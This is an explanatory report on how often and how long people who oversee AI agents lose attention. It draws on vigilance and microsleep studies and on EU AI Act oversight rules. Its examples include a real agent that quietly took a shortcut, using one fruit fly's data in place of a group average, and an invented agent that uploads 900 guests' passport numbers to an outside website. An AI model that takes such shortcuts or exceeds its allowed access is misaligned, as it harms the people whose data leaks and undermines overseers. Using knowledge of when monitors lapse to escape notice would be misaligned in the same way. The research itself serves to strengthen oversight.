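# Undetected attention lapses in people who monitor AI agents over long sessions

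## The overseer's task and what counts as an attention lapse

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human direction. Agents can work for hours on a single task, and organisations that run them often make a person, called the overseer, responsible for watching the agent and stopping or correcting it when something goes wrong. Most of the watching is uneventful, and in these conditions even rested people stop taking in what is in front of them for a few seconds at a time. Psychologists call these attention lapses.

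Researchers have counted attention lapses in drivers, shift workers and volunteers who press a button when a light comes on. No published study appears to have counted them in people who oversee AI agents for hours. Any estimate for overseers therefore has to come from studies of other tasks, and how well it applies depends on what overseers do and what the study counted as a lapse.

### What overseers do

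In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring an AI-supported task and intervening in it, typically while the system runs, to reduce its risks sufficiently. Writers on oversight often distinguish a human "in the loop", who approves the system's output, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system work and can step in.

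*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes three practices for overseeing agents. Steering happens before the run, when the overseer limits which files and services the agent may touch, caps its budget, decides which actions will need approval, and revises its plan. Real-time monitoring happens during the run and covers reading the log of actions, approving single steps when the agent pauses to ask, and stopping the agent. Post-hoc auditing happens after the run, when someone reconstructs what the agent did and checks the result. Usage varies a little. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), for instance, describes a person who steers the agent throughout its run, which Passi and Singh would call monitoring.

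"Monitoring" covers both live watching and approving single actions, but a lapse affects them very differently. An agent that has stopped to ask permission will usually wait, so a five-second lapse just delays it by five seconds. In live watching, the log keeps scrolling during the lapse, and it can be long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that at an ordinary pace would take about half an hour.

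Many people who are supposed to oversee an agent do not watch it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents live, and they skimmed when they did. They put their effort into setting up the task and reviewing the code afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers tended to split work into small pieces that an agent finished quickly, so the interviews provide little evidence about people whose job is to watch one agent for hours. People who approve fewer individual steps do not always intervene less. An Anthropic study of its coding agent Claude Code, summarised in Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, found that experienced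 users let the agent proceed without approving each action but interrupted it more often.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

European law will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

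The article names only one human weakness, automation bias. It doesn't mention fatigue or lapses, and it sets no limit on how long an overseer may keep watch. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth complains that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the necessary skills, attention or motivation, or for how long. He is right about duration but goes too far on skills, because Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, as Langer and colleagues' report explains.

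Neither duty applies yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. According to the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

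### One overseer's afternoon

Ines, an invented overseer, works for a hotel chain. From one o'clock to five she oversees an agent that is moving 60,000 guest records from an old booking system to a new one. The agent is probably not high-risk in the Act's sense, but her employer wants an overseer anyway. Before the run she steers the agent by setting limits on what it may do. It may read the old system but not delete from it, and it needs her approval to email guests. She forgets to restrict its web access. During the run she monitors a scrolling log, and about every twenty minutes the agent pauses and asks her to approve a batch. At five she will audit the work by reading the agent's summary and comparing a sample of new records with the originals.

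At ten past two the agent misreads a date format and swaps day and month in several hundred arrival dates. The wrong dates are now in the new system, which opens to hotel staff the next morning. Ines can catch them at once, when she approves the batch, or at five. This is a persistent event, meaning one that stays visible and correctable until someone deals with it. Passi and Singh saw a real example in a biology laboratory, where an agent that was supposed to average the movements of a group of fruit flies used the movements of a single fly instead. The final number happened to fall within tolerance, and the team found the shortcut only when they went back through the agent's steps. They had not been watching it live, so a few seconds' inattention during the run would have made no difference.

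At twenty past three, Ines's agent comes across a file in an obsolete format and uploads it, with the passport numbers of 900 guests, to a free conversion website. The address stays on her screen for eight seconds before newer lines push it out of view, and the upload finishes after twenty seconds. This is a transient event, meaning that its evidence disappears from view or its harm is done within seconds. The stored log keeps the line, so Ines may well discover the upload at five o'clock, but by then the passport numbers have already left the company.

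Many events fall in between. If the agent had queued a mistaken email for ten minutes before sending it, Ines would have had that long to cancel it. A five-second lapse takes up most of the time the web address was on screen, but less than one percent of the email's ten minutes in the queue.

### Lapses and the things people confuse with them

If Ines misses the upload, one explanation is a lapse, which is a brief, unintended failure to take in the task or respond to it, usually lasting seconds. This definition does not specify what causes the failure.

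A microsleep is a lapse caused by a few seconds of sleep, and researchers identify it by brain activity, eye closure or both. Mind wandering is thinking about something other than the task, with or without knowing it. Only some mind wandering counts as a lapse, since Ines might be planning dinner and still notice a strange web address, or she might have chosen to plan dinner, which makes her inattention intentional. In mind blanking, a person is awake but, when asked, reports having had nothing in mind. It is hard to tell from this report alone whether the person's mind was blank, they were briefly drowsy, or they had already forgotten what they were thinking.

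Ines could also have missed the upload without a lapse. If she had turned to answer her phone, she would have been looking away deliberately. If she had gone to a meeting and trusted the log to keep a record, nobody would have been watching, which seems to be normal among the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. She could have missed the swapped dates through shallow review, in which someone who is awake and engaged accepts an agent's work after checking too little of its substance. Asked to approve the batch, she might open two records, find that they look tidy, and click yes.

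The research literature does not consistently distinguish attention lapses from shallow review or off-task thought. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) uses "lapse in effective oversight" for what this report calls shallow review. *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2021) counts any off-task thought as a lapse, whether or not performance suffers. Counts based on such different definitions cannot be averaged together.

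Some cases strain the definition:

- Ines's eyes are on the log while her mind is on a quarrel with her sister, and eight lines go by unread. This is a lapse, with mind wandering as its cause. It is a lapse even if all eight lines were harmless, because a lapse and a missed event are different things, and most lapses in a quiet session will coincide with nothing important.
- A yellow warning appears. Ines reads it, decides to deal with it after the current batch, and forgets. She took the warning in, so this is a failure of memory. It can last an hour, and her attention to the log may be perfect throughout.
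- An approval request pops up and she clicks yes within half a second, having read nothing. If her attention had dropped for a moment, this is a lapse, even though she responded. If she has fallen into the habit of approving everything, it is shallow review. One click cannot settle which; a whole afternoon of clicks might.
- She daydreams for four minutes. "Usually lasting seconds" leaves room for this, but a study that counts it as one lapse and a study that measures its length will give very different impressions of her afternoon.

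That last case is why three quantities need separate names. Lapses per hour is the number of separate lapses in an hour. Share of time lapsing is the fraction of a session spent in lapses. Twelve five-second lapses in an hour total 60 seconds, or 1.7 percent of the hour, as does a single one-minute lapse. Lapse proportion is used in experiments with separate trials, and is the share of trials on which a person responds without attending to the stimulus. Many papers call it the "lapse rate", which is easy to confuse with lapses per hour.

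### How researchers measure lapses

The simplest method is to give people signals to answer and record the ones they miss or answer late. The standard version is the psychomotor vigilance task (PVT), which usually lasts ten minutes. A signal appears at unpredictable intervals of two to ten seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible. An alert person responds in about a quarter of a second, and a response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The test records nothing between signals, so it can miss a three-second lapse entirely. It also doesn't show why a response was late. The half-second threshold is strict by an overseer's standards, since a person who answers after 0.6 seconds has lapsed on the PVT but would have had ample time to notice Ines's web address.

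Where people must judge what they see, researchers can estimate lapses from the pattern of errors. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* uses a model in which a person is either attentive, and decides from the stimulus, or inattentive, and guesses. Write λ for the lapse proportion, a for the chance that an attentive person is right and g for the chance that a guess is right. Then

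share of correct answers = (1 − λ)a + λg.

Suppose a person is right on 98 percent of trials when attentive (a = 0.98), lapses on 6 percent of trials (λ = 0.06), and guesses correctly on half of those lapses (g = 0.5). They are then right on about 95 percent of all trials, and half their lapses produce no error. The model can estimate the overall proportion of lapses but cannot reliably identify the trials on which they occurred, and the estimate depends on the assumption that inattentive people guess.

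Tracking tasks record behavior continuously, so they can catch lapses that fall between signals. The person steers a cursor to follow a constantly moving target, and if their hand goes still while the target keeps moving, the researcher can time the start and end of the lapse. This is the most direct way to measure how long lapses last. But a still hand doesn't show whether the person is asleep or distracted, and constant steering is a different job from reading a log. A related test asks people to tap along with a steady beat. Löffler and colleagues played 400 beats, one every 1.6 seconds, and took uneven tapping as a sign of inattention. This test gives one score per person and doesn't identify individual lapses.

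Cameras can record eye closure, often as the share of time the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. This measure detects drowsiness well, but it doesn't detect mind wandering when the eyes are open. A glance down at the keyboard can also look like a drooping eyelid.

Researchers can identify a microsleep in brain recordings, usually scalp electroencephalography (EEG), by the slower waves of early sleep. Lapses while awake produce weaker signals. Löffler and colleagues review studies in which people who reported being off task had a smaller P3, a brain response that begins about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, and stronger alpha waves, which are associated with inward attention. Researchers typically find these differences by averaging over many trials, so they are weak evidence of whether someone is paying attention at a given moment.

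Only the person can report what they were thinking, so researchers use thought probes, which interrupt people to ask what was on their mind just before. Löffler and colleagues gave each participant about 92 probes over 640 trials of a task with digits, and participants answered "on task" or "not on task". These two options don't separate mind wandering from mind blanking. Probes also miss whatever happens between them, and a probe may make the person more alert. It may also disrupt the task, so the researchers excluded the two trials after each probe. Sleepiness scales require less of the person. On the Karolinska scale, for example, people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The rating covers the past few minutes and can't show how many lapses occurred or when.

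These methods are not interchangeable, because they appear to measure different things. Löffler and colleagues tested whether lapses explain why people's slowest responses predict their intelligence better than their fastest ones do. Among 85 participants, adjusting for uneven tapping weakened this pattern somewhat, adjusting for thought probes weakened it less, and adjusting for a questionnaire about everyday mind wandering had no detectable effect.

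### Measurements in people who oversee agents

The closest study so far is by Dissanayake and colleagues. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, and recorded gaze through smart glasses, heart and breathing signals through a watch, and every keystroke. The tasks took minutes, and the analysis covers whether people found planted defects but does not count lapses. When participants caught a defect, they had spent 62 percent of the task not typing, against 43 percent when they missed it. They were probably reading carefully during that time. Software that treated an idle keyboard as a lapse would have flagged the better overseers. Gaze did not reliably predict who would catch the defect, and the heart and breathing signals did not distinguish those who caught it from those who missed it.

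*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper, proposes tracking whether an overseer disagrees with the agent less often over time. This would be easy to measure, but it would pick up slow drift over a session rather than brief lapses, and a falling rate of disagreement could equally come from growing trust or from an agent that has stopped making mistakes. The nearest evidence on sustained attention to automated systems comes from other kinds of supervision, such as the simulated control of several drones at once in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019). The evidence on lapses that last seconds comes mostly from the laboratory.

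## How often rested people lapse, and for how long

The most detailed count of lapses in rested people comes from Peiris, Jones and colleagues (2006), *Frequent lapses of responsiveness during an extended visuomotor tracking task*, in which 15 men turned a steering wheel to keep an arrow on a target that wandered from side to side on a screen. They could see the target's path eight seconds ahead. Each man steered for an hour without a break, and again at least a week later. The men were students and hospital staff aged 18 to 36, and all believed they had slept normally the night before. They had slept 7.8 hours on average, although one had slept only 5.1. Every session took place between 12:30 and 17:00.

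To find lapses, the researchers marked flat spots in the steering record, where the arrow stood still while the target moved. One of them also watched the video of each man's face, without knowing how well the man was steering, and marked when he appeared to be asleep, mainly because his eyes stayed closed. Either sign counted as a lapse if it lasted at least a second. When both occurred together, the researchers called the event a definite microsleep.

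Fourteen of the 15 men lapsed at least once. Across all 15, the average was 39.3 lapses per hour, and the average lapse lasted 3.4 seconds. The men spent an average of 5.0 percent of their time lapsing, or three minutes in every hour, with individuals ranging from zero to 26.3 percent. Multiplying the average number of lapses by their average length gives only 3.7 percent, because the average length gives every man equal weight and the men who lapsed often also tended to lapse for longer. Definite microsleeps were less common, at 15.2 per hour. They most often lasted two to three seconds, and longer ones were progressively rarer.

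Most of these lapses were microsleeps. Only about five of the 39 lapses per hour occurred without visible signs of sleep, and while a man looked alert, the arrow he was steering stopped less than once an hour. The count leaves out times when a man steered tolerably well while thinking about something else.

Lapses became more frequent until about the middle of the hour and then less frequent until the end. Among the men who had definite microsleeps, the first came after 22 minutes on average, though one man had his after five and a half minutes and another only after 51. The later improvement surprised the researchers, since nobody had taken a break and there was no clock in view. But the men knew the session would last an hour, so they may have sensed the end was near and tried harder. Peiris and colleagues also suggest that the lapses themselves may have acted as brief rests, but the experiment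 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Peiris and colleagues chose conditions that favoured sleep. The room was quiet, dim and warm (22 to 25°C), the chair was comfortable, and the men had eaten lunch and gone without caffeine for at least four hours. The sessions were in the early afternoon, when alertness tends to dip. The researchers warn that drivers on a real road would probably lapse much less, because driving is more stimulating and a lapse at the wheel can kill. Other features of the experiment favoured alertness, since the men knew they were on camera and the researchers had told them to stay alert and steer as well as they could. The result is best read as showing what can happen to rested people in a sleepy room, and it would be a mistake to treat 39 lapses per hour as normal for office work. Still, Ines starts her watch at one o'clock, probably just after lunch, and her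 office may well be warm and quiet.

### Why other studies find different rates

A harder task seems to keep people awake but makes them slower to answer. Buckley, Helton and colleagues (2016), in *Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps during tracking, psychomotor vigilance, and dual tasks*, gave 23 rested adults three half-hour tasks in one afternoon, with 15-minute breaks between them. The participants followed a moving disc with a joystick in one task, did the PVT in another, and did both at once in the third. The group had 51 microsleeps with the joystick alone (the paper gives 52 in one place) and five with both tasks together. Late answers, which are counted as lapses in the PVT, were more common with both tasks. The median participant had three in the PVT alone and 15 when also steering, even after the researchers subtracted 34 milliseconds from response times to allow for the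 harder task.

Buckley and colleagues call these late answers attention lapses. They argue that people have limited mental resources and that the combined task uses them up faster, because late answers increased more steeply over the half hour in that task. However, some answers may have been late simply because participants were busy steering, which need not involve a lapse. They steered as accurately in the combined task as with the joystick alone, so they may have given steering priority over the button. If the pattern carries over to oversight, an overseer who answers email while the agent runs is less likely to nod off and more likely to react late to the log.

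The joystick task also produced fewer microsleeps than the steering task, about four per hour compared with 15, although both studies counted a microsleep only when tracking failed and the eyes were closing at the same time. One likely reason is that the joystick sessions were shorter. The men in Peiris and colleagues' study took 22 minutes on average to reach their first definite microsleep, which would leave little time for more in a half-hour task.

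The rate of missed signals also depends on how easy the signal is to see. Snipes, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Extended wakefulness alters the relationship between EEG oscillations and performance*, tested 18 young adults in an armchair in a dark room. In the PVT, where a counter always appeared in the centre of the screen, rested participants lapsed on 3 percent of trials. In a second test, they kept their eyes on a central mark while faint grey circles appeared at unpredictable places to one side, each shrinking to nothing within half a second. The same rested participants failed to respond on 12 percent of these trials. Many of the circles were hard to see. With their eyes open, participants missed 1.3 percent of the circles nearest the mark and 26.0 percent of the furthest. No distance made the circles invisible, as Snipes and colleagues point out, so attention probably played some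 part even at the edges. But the 12 percent includes both lapses and misses caused by the limits of peripheral vision, and the proportion of each can't be determined from the study.

The lowest count comes from brain recordings. In *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* (Francis-Pester, Manousakis and colleagues, 2025), 34 adults stayed awake for 26 hours and took a ten-minute PVT every two hours from the fourth hour onwards. The researchers counted a microsleep when slow brain waves typical of sleep lasted more than three seconds without a blink. They found 469 microsleeps, but only six came in the first 16 hours, before the participants had begun to lose sleep. Each person took seven tests in those 16 hours, making about 40 hours of testing across all participants, or one microsleep every six or seven hours of testing.

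| Study | Task | What counted | Result in rested people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peiris and colleagues | Steering, 60 minutes | Arrow still or face asleep for at least 1 second | 39.3 per hour |
| Buckley and colleagues | Joystick, 30 minutes | Tracking fails while eyes close, with signs of drowsiness | About 4 per hour |
| Buckley and colleagues | PVT, 30 minutes | Answer slower than 0.5 seconds | 6 per hour (median) |
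| Buckley and colleagues | Joystick and PVT together, 30 minutes | Answer slower than 0.5 seconds, after correction | 30 per hour (median) |
| Snipes and colleagues | PVT, 10 minutes | Answer slower than 0.5 seconds | 3% of trials |
| Snipes and colleagues | Faint circles, 12 minutes | No answer within 1 second | 12% of trials |
| Francis-Pester and colleagues | PVT with brain recording, 10 minutes | More than 3 seconds of sleep-like brain waves | About 1 in 6 to 7 hours |

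The highest hourly count in the table is more than 200 times the lowest, but the counts are much closer when studies use the same task and definition of a lapse. A ten-minute PVT contains about a hundred signals, so the 3 percent of late answers that Snipes and colleagues found is about three per test. Francis-Pester and colleagues found about two per test in rested people, and Buckley and colleagues' median works out at one.

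Part of the large gap in microsleeps comes from the three-second minimum, which would have excluded the most common microsleeps in the steering task. The threshold can't explain the whole gap, because *How and when EEG reflects changes in neuronal connectivity*, another study of people kept awake for a long time, counted eye closures longer than one second, and these also started near zero and increased with hours awake. Dim light can't explain the gap either, since Francis-Pester and colleagues also kept their laboratory dim. But their participants had a week of regular eight-hour nights beforehand, tests at all times of day, and nearly two hours between tests to move around. The unbroken hour after lunch is therefore the most plausible reason for the high count in the steering task, but this is a guess, because none of these studies changed one condition at a time.

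### Differences between individuals

Almost none of the 15 men had a lapse rate close to the average of 39.3 per hour. Eight of them had definite microsleeps, and those eight averaged 72.5 lapses per hour. By subtraction, the other seven averaged between one and two. Two men had 123 and 144 definite microsleeps over their two hours at the wheel. Poor sleep the night before probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because all five men who had definite microsleeps in the first session had them again in the second.

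Buckley and colleagues also found that a few people had most of the microsleeps. Eleven of their 23 participants had none in either tracking task, while two people had 32 of the 51 microsleeps in the joystick task. This makes published averages easy to misread. Buckley and colleagues report that earlier studies of monotonous tasks found averages of 29 to 79 microsleeps per hour. The lower figure matches the average for the eight men in the steering study who had any definite microsleeps. Including the seven men who had none lowers that average to 15 per hour.

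Late answers varied just as widely, from none to 76 in half an hour of the PVT. People who gave many late answers in the PVT alone also gave many in the combined task (correlation 0.81), so the tendency seems fairly stable, at least within one afternoon. But people with many late answers weren't especially likely to have many microsleeps. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the two are separate problems, and cite an earlier study by Innes, Poudel and Jones that also found no correlation. Buckley and colleagues could have missed a modest link, because they had so few participants and half of them had no microsleeps. Still, the results give employers little reason to expect a ten-minute reaction test to identify the overseers who will fall asleep.

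Age is a poor predictor too. It made no difference among the men in the steering study, though the oldest was only 36. In Francis-Pester and colleagues' study, adults aged 21 to 33 and adults aged 50 to 65 had almost no microsleeps when rested, but after more than 16 hours awake, the younger group had about four times as many as the older group. A few vulnerable young people accounted for much of that difference. Individual totals in the younger group ranged from zero to 127 over the five tests taken during sleep deprivation.

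An employer who planned for the average would therefore be too cautious about roughly half of its overseers and far too relaxed about a few. The data also come from small groups of healthy, mostly young volunteers, and several of the studies screened out people with sleep disorders, some of whom will be in a real workforce.

### Sleep-like waves in an awake brain

Closed eyes explain why a person stops responding during a microsleep, but people also lapse with their eyes open. One proposal is that small parts of the brain briefly go to sleep while the rest stays awake. In deep sleep, brain cells alternate between firing and falling silent together, which produces large, slow waves in a brain recording. *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon* (D'Ambrosio, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that this can also happen in patches of the brain while a person is awake. In rats kept awake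 for too long, groups of cells in the cortex briefly fell silent while the animals were up and moving. When this happened in areas that control movement, the rats did worse at reaching for a sugar pellet. In another study, surgical patients with electrodes inside their brains took the PVT, and their brain cells responded weakly and late just before a lapse.

Most evidence linking sleep-like slow waves to attention lapses comes from animals or sleep-deprived people. In *Predicting lapses of attention with sleep-like slow waves*, Andrillon, Burns and colleagues (2021) looked for these waves in 26 healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. A new face or digit appeared about once a second, and participants pressed a button for each one except a smiling face or the digit 3, which made up one item in nine. Every 30 to 70 seconds, a thought probe let them report mind wandering and mind blanking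 separately. Each person answered 60 probes over about an hour and three-quarters, including rests, while 63 electrodes recorded their brain activity.

Participants said they had been focused on the task at 48 percent of the probes. They reported mind wandering at about 39 percent and a blank mind at about 12 percent. Yet they missed only 3.1 percent of the faces and 1.7 percent of the digits that required a press. They wrongly pressed on about a third of the exceptions, where they had to hold back. The same people doing the same task could therefore appear inattentive about half the time if researchers count self-reports, or about 2 percent of the time if they count missed presses.

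Slow waves were more common in the 20 seconds before a report of mind wandering or mind blanking than before a report of being on task, and the link was strongest in the last five seconds. When a slow wave appeared over the front of the head while a face or digit was on screen, the person tended to respond faster and was more likely to press when they shouldn't. When it appeared towards the back, responses were slower and misses were more common. Andrillon and colleagues suggest that waves at the front interfere with holding back a habitual response, and waves at the back with processing what the person sees. By analogy, the first failure might be Ines approving a batch before she has read the request, and the second might be her missing a log line, but nobody has recorded slow waves in people approving an agent's actions.

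Andrillon and colleagues defined slow waves as the largest tenth of the candidate waves at each electrode, so even a perfectly alert person would have had some. Their study can therefore show when slow waves tend to occur, but not how many a rested person normally has. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not measure whether brain cells fell silent, and they call the link with sleep tentative. They also expect slow waves to predict lapses weakly or not at all when people are wide awake and absorbed in what they are doing.

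Later tests have given mixed results. Pinggal, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep-Like Slow Waves during Wakefulness Mediate Attention and Vigilance Difficulties*, gave a sustained attention task to 32 adults with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 31 without. People with more slow waves per minute missed more signals and responded more slowly and erratically, and the ADHD group had more slow waves over the sides and back of the head. Pinggal said in PsyPost's *Scientists link daytime sleep-like brain waves to attention lapses in ADHD* that the waves occur in everyone and become more likely with tiredness and time on a task. The study's results support the proposal, but Andrillon is the senior author of this study too, and a comparison between people can't show that the waves cause the errors.

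In the test with faint circles, an independent group, Snipes and colleagues, looked at bursts of theta waves, which are somewhat faster than the waves Andrillon and colleagues targeted and also increase with sleepiness. These bursts did not predict misses in rested participants, but the largest ones did after a short night and about 20 hours awake. Participants then missed 33 percent of circles that followed bursts in the top tenth by size, compared with 23 percent after the smallest. This doesn't rule out an effect in rested people, because the study had only 18 participants and many misses depended on where the circle appeared, which would have blurred any effect of brain state. For now, local sleep is a good explanation of lapses in tired people but remains unproven in rested people, and the counts in the table don't depend on it.

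### Which task is closest to watching an agent's log

Andrillon and colleagues' task with faces and digits is the closest to Ines's work. In both, items arrive at a steady pace, almost all of them are routine, and the person has to notice the occasional one that calls for a different response. But the exceptions in the task came about every nine seconds, and participants knew exactly what to look for and could recognise it at a glance. Ines may see thousands of harmless lines before a harmful one, which she must read and understand to recognise. Participants also pressed a button for each ordinary item, which gave them something to do and showed the researchers when they had missed one. Ines does nothing when a line is harmless, so most of her lapses would leave no record.

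The steering task is less like reading, but its length and monotony are closer to those of an overseer's afternoon. It is also the best source here on how long lapses last. Steering could produce more or fewer lapses than watching a log. Watching a log requires almost no movement, and Buckley and colleagues' evidence suggests that easier tasks lead to more microsleeps. But reading about an agent's work may be more interesting than following a target, and an overseer can usually stand up or get a coffee.

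The faint circles resemble a transient event, but they vanished within half a second, while the web address in Ines's log stayed on screen for eight. If she lapsed for 3.4 seconds just as it appeared, she would still have more than four seconds to read it, so the 12 percent of missed circles can't be applied to her log. Ines also watches for four hours, while the longest unbroken stretch in any of the studies in the table was one hour, which is a problem for all of these comparisons.

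## How lapses change over minutes and hours of watching

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to care, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

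Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. People watched it for two hours and reported any double jumps they saw. The share they detected fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories where about 30 signals appeared each hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent. In the other two, it started near 70 percent and ended just above 50 percent, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

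Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. In most tasks the fall is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In very demanding tasks it can begin within a few minutes.

The decrement mainly affects brief signals. Donald Broadbent, a British psychologist, reviewed the early experiments in 1971 and concluded that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Other researchers found that people detect more signals the longer each one lasts, up to about four seconds. Ines's web address stays on screen for eight seconds, but she has to read and interpret it, whereas a double jump is obvious at a glance.

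### Three reasons for missing more signals

Suppose the agent uploads the passport file late in the afternoon and Ines doesn't react. She may have become worse at telling a suspicious address from an ordinary one than she was at one o'clock. Researchers call this ability "sensitivity". Or she may have noticed that the address was odd but, after hours of harmless oddities, wanted more evidence before stopping the agent. Researchers call the amount of evidence a person demands before reporting something the "criterion". Or she may have lapsed and not taken in the line at all.

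Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the share of signals detected can't show whether people are perceiving signals less well or have become more reluctant to report them. False alarms help distinguish the two, because a more reluctant person makes fewer of them as well as reporting fewer real signals. But people in most vigilance experiments make hardly any false alarms from the start. When that number can barely fall, growing reluctance looks like worsening perception. Lapses can also look like reluctance, because a person who isn't attending makes neither correct reports nor false alarms.

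A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch, by 0.73 standardised units on average. Critics argued in 2016 that scarce false alarms could make sensitivity appear to fall when it hadn't, which would cast doubt on much of the older evidence. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but think it goes too far to dismiss every measured loss of sensitivity.

A better method is to vary how obvious the signals are and plot how often people report each kind. The resulting curve is called a psychometric function:

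P(report) = g + (1 − g − l)F(x).

Here x is the strength of the signal, such as the width of the gap in a task where people must report wide gaps between two dots. F(x) is the chance that an attentive person reports a signal of that strength, and it rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. The S moves to the right when people are more reluctant to report, because they then need a stronger signal, and it becomes less steep when they perceive the signal less well. The overall chance of a report rises from g to 1 − l, where g is the chance of a report when the signal is far too weak to justify one, and l is the chance of missing a signal that no attentive person would miss.

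If people guess during lapses, g covers the lapses in which they guess "yes" and l covers those in which they guess "no" or do nothing. Together they make up the lapse proportion. (The letter g had a different meaning in the earlier formula for correct answers, where it was the chance that a guess is right.)

A hypothetical participant, when attentive, reports half of all 20 mm gaps, 84 percent of 22 mm gaps and nearly all 26 mm gaps. With g = 0.01 and l = 0.03, the chance of reporting a 22 mm gap is 0.01 + 0.96 × 0.84, or about 82 percent. The table shows the effects of three changes during the watch, one at a time. More frequent lapses raise l to 0.09, greater reluctance to report gaps moves the curve 1 mm to the right, and poorer perception makes judgments of the gap 50 percent more variable.

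| | 20 mm gap | 22 mm gap | 26 mm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 49% | 82% | 97% |
| More lapses | 46% | 77% | 91% |
| More reluctance | 31% | 67% | 96% |
| Poorer perception | 49% | 73% | 95% |

Reluctance to report signals mainly makes people miss doubtful ones and barely affects obvious ones. Lapses make people miss both, so a rise in missed obvious signals is the best sign that lapses have increased.

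### Lapses increase, but perception may not worsen

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted curves of this kind to data from 99 young adults. Participants spent 20 minutes judging whether the gap between two dots exceeded a standard width, and the researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four (McCarley and Yamani, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, 2020). By the end, participants lapsed more, were more reluctant to report wide gaps, and were worse at telling them from narrow ones. Four minutes with few signals gives too little data to draw a curve for one person, so the researchers pooled information across the group, and their results describe the average participant better than any individual.

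Later studies confirmed the increase in lapses but mostly did not find worse perception. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, reanalysed data from 553 people who had taken a different test, in which they judged which way an arrow pointed and pressed another key if it was slightly out of place. Lapses and reluctance clearly increased over the session, but perception did not change. The researchers suggest that people in the dots task had to remember the standard width and that their memory of it became less precise. This explanation is plausible, and an overseer, who also has to remember what counts as suspicious, could lose accuracy in the same way.

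Results from the dots task have varied. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, ran it online with groups of 102 and 192 people. They found decisive evidence that lapses and reluctance increased, but no strong evidence for or against a change in perception. The preprint *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a version, taken by 356 people, that was meant to strain perception with flickering visual noise over the dots and 40 pairs a minute. The results were still decisive evidence against a loss of perception. The preprint also attributes an apparent loss in an earlier study to an unsuitable statistical model.

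The task closest to an overseer's work used numbers instead of dots. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Participants saw four three-digit readings of network activity every 1.5 seconds and pressed a key when the four together seemed malicious. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious readings 510, but both varied enough to overlap. One set in five was malicious. The watch lasted 12 minutes, and the researchers analysed data from 180 people.

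Lapses rose from about 5 percent of trials in the first four minutes to 7 percent in the last four. The estimated chance that participants would press the key during a lapse fell from 70 percent to 56. Even 56 percent seems high for someone who isn't attending, so the model may be counting some hasty presses by half-attentive people as lapses. Reluctance didn't change, perhaps because the instructions gave participants an exact number, 500, to judge by. Perception seems to have improved slightly, but the evidence was inconclusive when the researchers compared the two halves of the session instead.

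Overall detection stayed at about three-quarters because l, the chance of missing an unmistakable attack, remained very low. For these participants, l was the lapse proportion times the chance of not pressing during a lapse, so it roughly doubled from 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 percent, to 0.07 × 0.44, or 3.1 percent. Ines would probably do nothing during a lapse, so almost all her lapses would count towards l. With the same lapse proportions, she would miss about 5 percent of unmistakable events at first and 7 percent later.

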